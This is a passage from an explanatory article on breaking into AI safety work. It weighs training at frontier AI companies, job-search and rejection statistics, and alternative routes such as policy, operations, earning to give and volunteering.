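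The example leaves out people who prepared and never got an opening, so it can't show how often the strategy works. The strategy also works only if openings come before AI can do the work. Still, the example supports building skills that are useful in several scenarios, and it supports spending a couple of years in engineering more than it supports a long doctorate on a narrow topic.

### Learning at companies that may do harm

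The most disputed part of the route is where to get the experience. 80,000 Hours thinks the best places to become a good machine learning engineer are probably the leading AI companies, which are also building the systems it considers dangerous. It names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the top three for learning empirical research.

In its separate review of such jobs, last substantially updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours concludes that "it's complicated". It thinks most jobs at these companies speed up the arrival of powerful AI and leave less time to make it safe. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway, since the person who gets the offer is probably better at it than the next candidate. But it believes some jobs in safety, security and governance reduce risk overall, even at a company whose other work increases it. It considers the career capital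 among the best available for AI safety, with some drawbacks. Colleagues may gradually change a person's views, high pay makes it hard to leave, and governments or independent evaluators may distrust someone who still owns shares in the company.

In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that "many roles" at leading AI companies had high potential for impact, but it later revised this to "some roles". Koehler (2024) explained that events during the intervening year had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs.

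In early 2024, before that revision, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the job board listed IT support, product management and general software engineering jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under a banner describing them as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. The critic argued that many applicants would know little about the companies' records and would apply straight from the listing without reading the review. A short warning on each listing would have helped. 80,000 Hours had removed one software job that looked more focused on making AI more capable than it had when first listed, but had left most of the others up.

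A staff member replied that the organisation did not think safety research at these companies was harmful overall, and that working there could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". The staff member answered the main question directly but referred the critic back to the review, which did not help applicants who never read it.

The objection became stronger in autumn 2026. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. In October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, addressed the companies' researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He acknowledged that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued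 that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting researchers for his nonprofit, LawZero, which he wrote lacked time and "people like you".

80,000 Hours published its case for some of these jobs two years before Bengio's essay, so it could not address his claim about recent events. Both think most of the companies' work is dangerous, but they disagree about whether a good safety researcher reduces risk by staying.

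Bengio's advice is also aimed at people who already have the experience a beginner wants. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explained that he was moving to METR because he believed AI companies were imposing unprecedented risks on society. His move shows that experience at an AI company can lead to a job at an independent evaluator, despite 80,000 Hours' concern that such employers might be wary. It isn't evidence about whether his work at Anthropic made the world safer.

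A beginner who agrees with Bengio can still follow most of the route, because 80,000 Hours also recommends learning software engineering at ordinary technology companies and start-ups. But they would miss out on what 80,000 Hours considers the best training in machine learning engineering, and the safety nonprofits where they might train instead often have too few managers to teach beginners.

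## Searching, changing direction and reading rejections

González Salmerón spent much of her 2025 workshop, *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, on how candidates with the right skills can find an opening. Speaking only for herself, she said that most people do not apply for enough jobs. She thinks applying is a skill that improves with practice, and that each attempt teaches people something about their strengths and weaknesses.

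One of the most common mistakes she sees is applicants trying to convince employers of their talent. Employers turn down many talented people. They have a problem and want to know whether the applicant can help. She therefore advises applicants to find out what the job is for, then show that they have done something similar in a job, as a volunteer or in a side project. In *How to become a better applicant in one week* (2026), Aaron Gertler, a writer at 80,000 Hours, compared two lines from a CV. He learned nothing from "Managed compliance documentation", because anyone could write it, but "Cut new client onboarding from 3 weeks to 5 days" showed a result.

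González Salmerón also thinks having an impact almost always involves some work that nobody requests or pays for. A would-be writer can publish something today, and someone interested in governance can write down which proposals they agree with and why. She wants people who offer to help an organisation to name a task, because a vague offer leaves the other person to think of one. Meeting people has probably helped her career most, and some recommended her for jobs after a 20-minute conversation at a conference.

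80,000 Hours also emphasises contacts in its guide. In *How to actually get a job*, a chapter of the 2026 edition, it estimates that answering a job-board listing typically has about a 1% chance of success, while 30–50% of jobs come through connections. It tells people early in their careers to expect to need 20 to 100 leads (anything that might turn into a job). These figures describe the whole labour market, and the share of jobs found through connections doesn't show how much an introduction would help a newcomer.

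Finally, she suggests considering a stepping-stone job that is less than ideal but makes it easier to move on soon, instead of spending months applying for great jobs. 80,000 Hours warns in the guide that people often take operations jobs at research organisations hoping to become researchers. This rarely works, because most employers treat the two as separate tracks.

### What the job board covers

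González Salmerón regularly recommends the 80,000 Hours job board but warns against treating it as a complete list. It omits jobs that employers fill privately and work that nobody advertises as a job, such as founding an organisation or doing independent research on a grant.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports an average of 63 AI-related listings a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Staff acknowledged that they had become better at adding jobs, which may explain some of the growth, and that they were surely wrong about some of the jobs they included. Most listings were for people with one to nine years' experience, and few were for beginners or senior people. Staff advised beginners to build career capital first, and suspected that employers often look for senior people without advertising.

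In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Zurek analysed newer listings from the board, dating from March 2023 to March 2026. If she and the staff counted the same kinds of job, the board averaged roughly 120 listings a month after the end of 2024, so growth continued but slowed. Staff had tagged research as a main skill in 43% of the listings, so more than half were mainly for people with other skills. Zurek had no data on applicants, so she could not tell which jobs were easier to get.

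Employers hire through the job board. In its half-year update for late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that a survey of 91 organisations found about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. It also supplied more weak candidates than in 2024.

### Early and late rejections

González Salmerón thinks an early rejection usually means that the applicant misunderstood what the organisation needs, and she recommends learning more about the field. If the rejection comes late, after a work test, she thinks it usually means that the applicant could not help as much as they thought, and she recommends working out why and improving the relevant skill.

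Gertler's experience as a recruiter suggests that early rejections can also happen because an application doesn't stand out. In one hiring round with just under 800 applicants, he and a colleague divided the pile, spent less than five minutes on each person and had to cut over 90%. Most of the people he rejected had made no particular mistake, but nothing set them apart. He also supports González Salmerón's reading, since the most common criticism he has seen in discussions of candidates is that they seem sharp but don't know AI safety. Applicants can't tell from a form email which of these was the problem. Fixing the CV first makes sense because it takes days, while building context takes months.

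Gertler is more optimistic about late rejections. In *High-impact roles hire differently*, he wrote that they usually mean someone else was an even better fit, and that he had rejected several qualified people for every one he hired. Employers also refer good candidates to each other. Coefficient Giving rejected him in 2018 and referred him to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hired him.

González Salmerón and Gertler disagree less than they seem to, because she is talking about people who fail a work test and he is talking mainly about people who do well but lose to someone better. Applicants who keep failing work tests should probably follow her advice, while those who keep losing in the final round have more reason to believe him. Applicants can't safely draw either conclusion from one attempt. *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, a forum post in favour of applying widely, also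 cautions that a single rejection provides little evidence.

### What 30 rejections reveal

If each application independently had a 3% chance of success, a figure chosen for illustration and not as an estimate of anyone's real chances, the probability that 30 applications all fail would be 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. That leaves about a 60% chance of at least one offer. Under these assumptions, an applicant who has failed 30 times has merely been unlucky, and another 30 applications would again give them about a 60% chance.

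Now suppose that half of applicants have a 6% chance each time and the other half have none. The average is still 3%, but the chance that a randomly chosen applicant gets an offer within 30 applications falls to about 42%. Rejections now also carry information, because people with no chance collect more of them:

| Rejections so far | Probability of being in the half with no chance | Chance that the next application succeeds |
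|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 65% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 86% | 0.8% |

Someone with 30 rejections would have only an 11% chance of getting an offer from another 30 applications. An applicant cannot tell from an employer's acceptance rate which version is closer to the truth, since both produce the same 3%. Presumably, real applicants fall between the two and few have no chance at all.

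"Apply more" is therefore sound advice for someone who has made only a few applications, because even in the harsher version, someone with ten rejections still has a 35% chance of being in the stronger half. It is also sound for someone who often reaches the last stages, since people with no chance would rarely get that far. Thirty rejections at the first stage are a good reason to change something. The 86% applies only if the person keeps sending the same kind of application for the same kind of job, so a better CV, a new skill or a different type of role could improve the odds.

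### Is there a rule for when to stop?

80,000 Hours has no published rule for when to give up on AI safety altogether. It does have rules of thumb for changing approach, in the job-hunting chapter of its guide:

- After more than 20 applications without an interview, ask someone in the area to review the materials. If they find no mistake, consider a different type of role.
- After more than five interviews without reaching the next stage, reassess how you present yourself, ideally with a mock interview.
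- After 10 interviews that led to the later stages a couple of times, keep going.

80,000 Hours wrote these rules for job-seekers in general and gives no data for the first two thresholds, but arithmetic makes them look reasonable. If one applicant in ten survives the first screen, about the most that Gertler's hiring round allowed, an average applicant has a 12% chance of failing 20 screens in a row. Some people will ask for a review they don't need, but this does them little harm. As for the last rule, 80,000 Hours says 3 to 10 people often reach the final stage. With five equally strong finalists each time, about a third of people who reached five finals would still have no offer.

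80,000 Hours' 2023 review of AI governance careers also gave a looser test for governance research. If someone applies widely and gets no promising offers and little encouragement, this "might be a significant signal" that they are unlikely to thrive in it. It added that their comparative advantage may lie elsewhere.

### Policy

Policy was the first alternative to technical research that González Salmerón suggested, and 80,000 Hours has changed its advice on how to enter it. In 2021 it wrote that research posts in AI policy were scarce. Until shortly before then, newcomers had needed to become one of the top 30 or so researchers in the field fairly quickly. It suggested that people who couldn't get a research post either keep building expertise or turn to policy positions, which "could absorb hundreds of people". Its *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) similarly described room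 for hundreds of people to build expertise. Both figures describe how many people could be useful, not how many vacancies there were.

By 2023, governments had become interested in regulating AI, and 80,000 Hours covered a wider range of work, including advocacy, industry roles and audits of AI companies. It described the standard track in government as starting at a fairly low level and working up. It suggested entry-level posts as a congressional staffer or in departments such as Commerce, Energy and State. 80,000 Hours updated the review in August 2024.

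80,000 Hours advised beginners in *The US AI policy landscape* (November 2025) not to insist on jobs about AI. An intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering phones, but will learn how policy gets made and meet people who can help later. According to the guide, most congressional jobs require few formal credentials, and a strong performer may go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. Federal agencies can take months to reply to an application. State jobs are generally less competitive and often bring more responsibility sooner, although Congress can override state laws.

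80,000 Hours repeated the point about states in its 2026 review, *AI policy in the US government*. But it no longer recommends a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior position usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who already have a lot of relevant career capital. Beginners can instead try fellowships, election campaigns or junior jobs at think tanks. This reverses part of the 2023 advice but is compatible with the 2025 advice about Congress, where promotion can be much faster.

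80,000 Hours gives no applicant numbers for state jobs, so "less competitive" may still mean difficult. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, and many are partisan. Policy research, like technical research, is competitive. GovAI, a research organisation that also trains people for AI policy, stated in a job advertisement, *Head of US Policy*, that its fellowship attracts nearly 20,000 applications a year and has more than 100 participants. That is an acceptance rate of roughly 0.5%.

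### Security, operations and communications

AI companies often want security skills. In Zurek's analysis, 49% of their 645 job listings had a security tag, compared with 37% for research. Zurek thought career programmes neglected security skills and recommended learning them. But they are unlikely to be a quick way in for people without a technical background, since the companies also wanted software engineering in many of the security listings.

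Operations appears in 15–19% of all listings and rarely requires technical training, which makes it look more accessible, but generalist openings are among those that draw hundreds of applicants. Experienced managers may do better, because employers asked for management skills in 52% of the 349 leadership listings and for research skills in only 9%. Zurek cautioned, though, that many leaders may still need some technical knowledge.

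Communications has the fewest openings of the three. The outreach tag appeared on 7% of all listings and 21% of those at nonprofits, and 80,000 Hours expected more opportunities in future. In its 2026 review of AI safety advocacy, it recommends the path to people with experience in campaigns, journalism or government relations. It warns that people who dislike tailoring a message to an audience that disagrees with them would probably not enjoy the work.

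80,000 Hours also recommends fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for AI safety and running the organisations that support them. Fieldbuilding requires no specific credentials, but it has few obvious entry points and gives people relatively weak career capital for jobs elsewhere. Election campaigns also have low barriers to entry, but they pay little and offer little job security.

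### Earning to give

González Salmerón said that donating part of your income from a job you are good at is sometimes "genuinely the best thing you can do", and not only a fallback. 80,000 Hours lists earning to give among its top career paths. Well-paid jobs can also be hard to get, but many rejected applicants already have one or are qualified for one, and earning to give doesn't require an offer from an AI safety employer.

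How much the donations achieve depends on whether the field lacks money or supervisors for new staff, and people in the field disagree about that. Gertler also noted that if the big AI companies go public, their shareholders may donate billions of dollars toward the problems 80,000 Hours works on. This would create many new jobs but probably make modest donations less important.

### Doing the work without the job

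Even a successful job search can take many hours of work. In *Applying to EA orgs*, a recruiter reported spending more than 100 hours applying to 16 organisations before being hired, despite having held four part-time roles in the movement. At that rate, 30 applications would take nearly five weeks of full-time work. The 2019 post *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes a single application that took 32 hours and ended in rejection after a work trial. Gertler says employers usually pay for long work tests, but applicants do much of the rest in their own time.

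Pauliina, who spent about seven months of 2025 mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, concluded that some people should stop applying. In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, she argued that repeated applications train people to look competent instead of teaching them to do the work. She recommended picking a risk and a promising way to reduce it, finding out who is working on it, and offering them specific help for free. The advice was for people who expect AI to transform society soon, keep getting rejected, can motivate themselves and have enough money. She had no objection to applying where the chances are good.

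Her best evidence came from plex, who encouraged the post and once handed over an organisation to a competent volunteer. On a smaller scale, Gertler drove cars and picked up rubbish at a small event, and its leaders referred him to another organisation that eventually hired him. Neither story shows how many volunteers never get a paid job.

Commenters were most worried about money. One had seen people feel pressure to leave jobs or degrees even though this would have put their families in financial trouble. Another recommended having at least six months' more savings than the plan requires. Others pointed out that people can keep a job and spend four to eight hours a week on a project. One reader warned that untrained volunteers can do harm in lobbying and policy advocacy, where they need contacts and experience first.

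A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied instead that many unsuccessful applicants do not yet meet the bar. The commenter advised them to apply for a wider range of jobs, including ones not on the job board, and to get a few years' training before trying again. *Rejected from all the "EA" Jobs you applied for?* suggests about five years, and gives examples of people who found no job through 80,000 Hours' listings and later did well elsewhere. If the commenter is right, unpaid projects may not help much, because beginners often learn faster with a manager and a team. But five years is a long wait for anyone who shares Pauliina's timelines.

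80,000 Hours also recommends projects, but much shorter ones. Its guide suggests spending a weekend on one of the employer's actual problems before an interview. A high school student who applied to 80,000 Hours for a web engineering job sent in a redesign of its career quiz and went straight into the top few candidates. In 2023, 80,000 Hours advised limiting independent governance research to about a month or a bit longer, unless the person gets funding or very encouraging feedback from people in the field.
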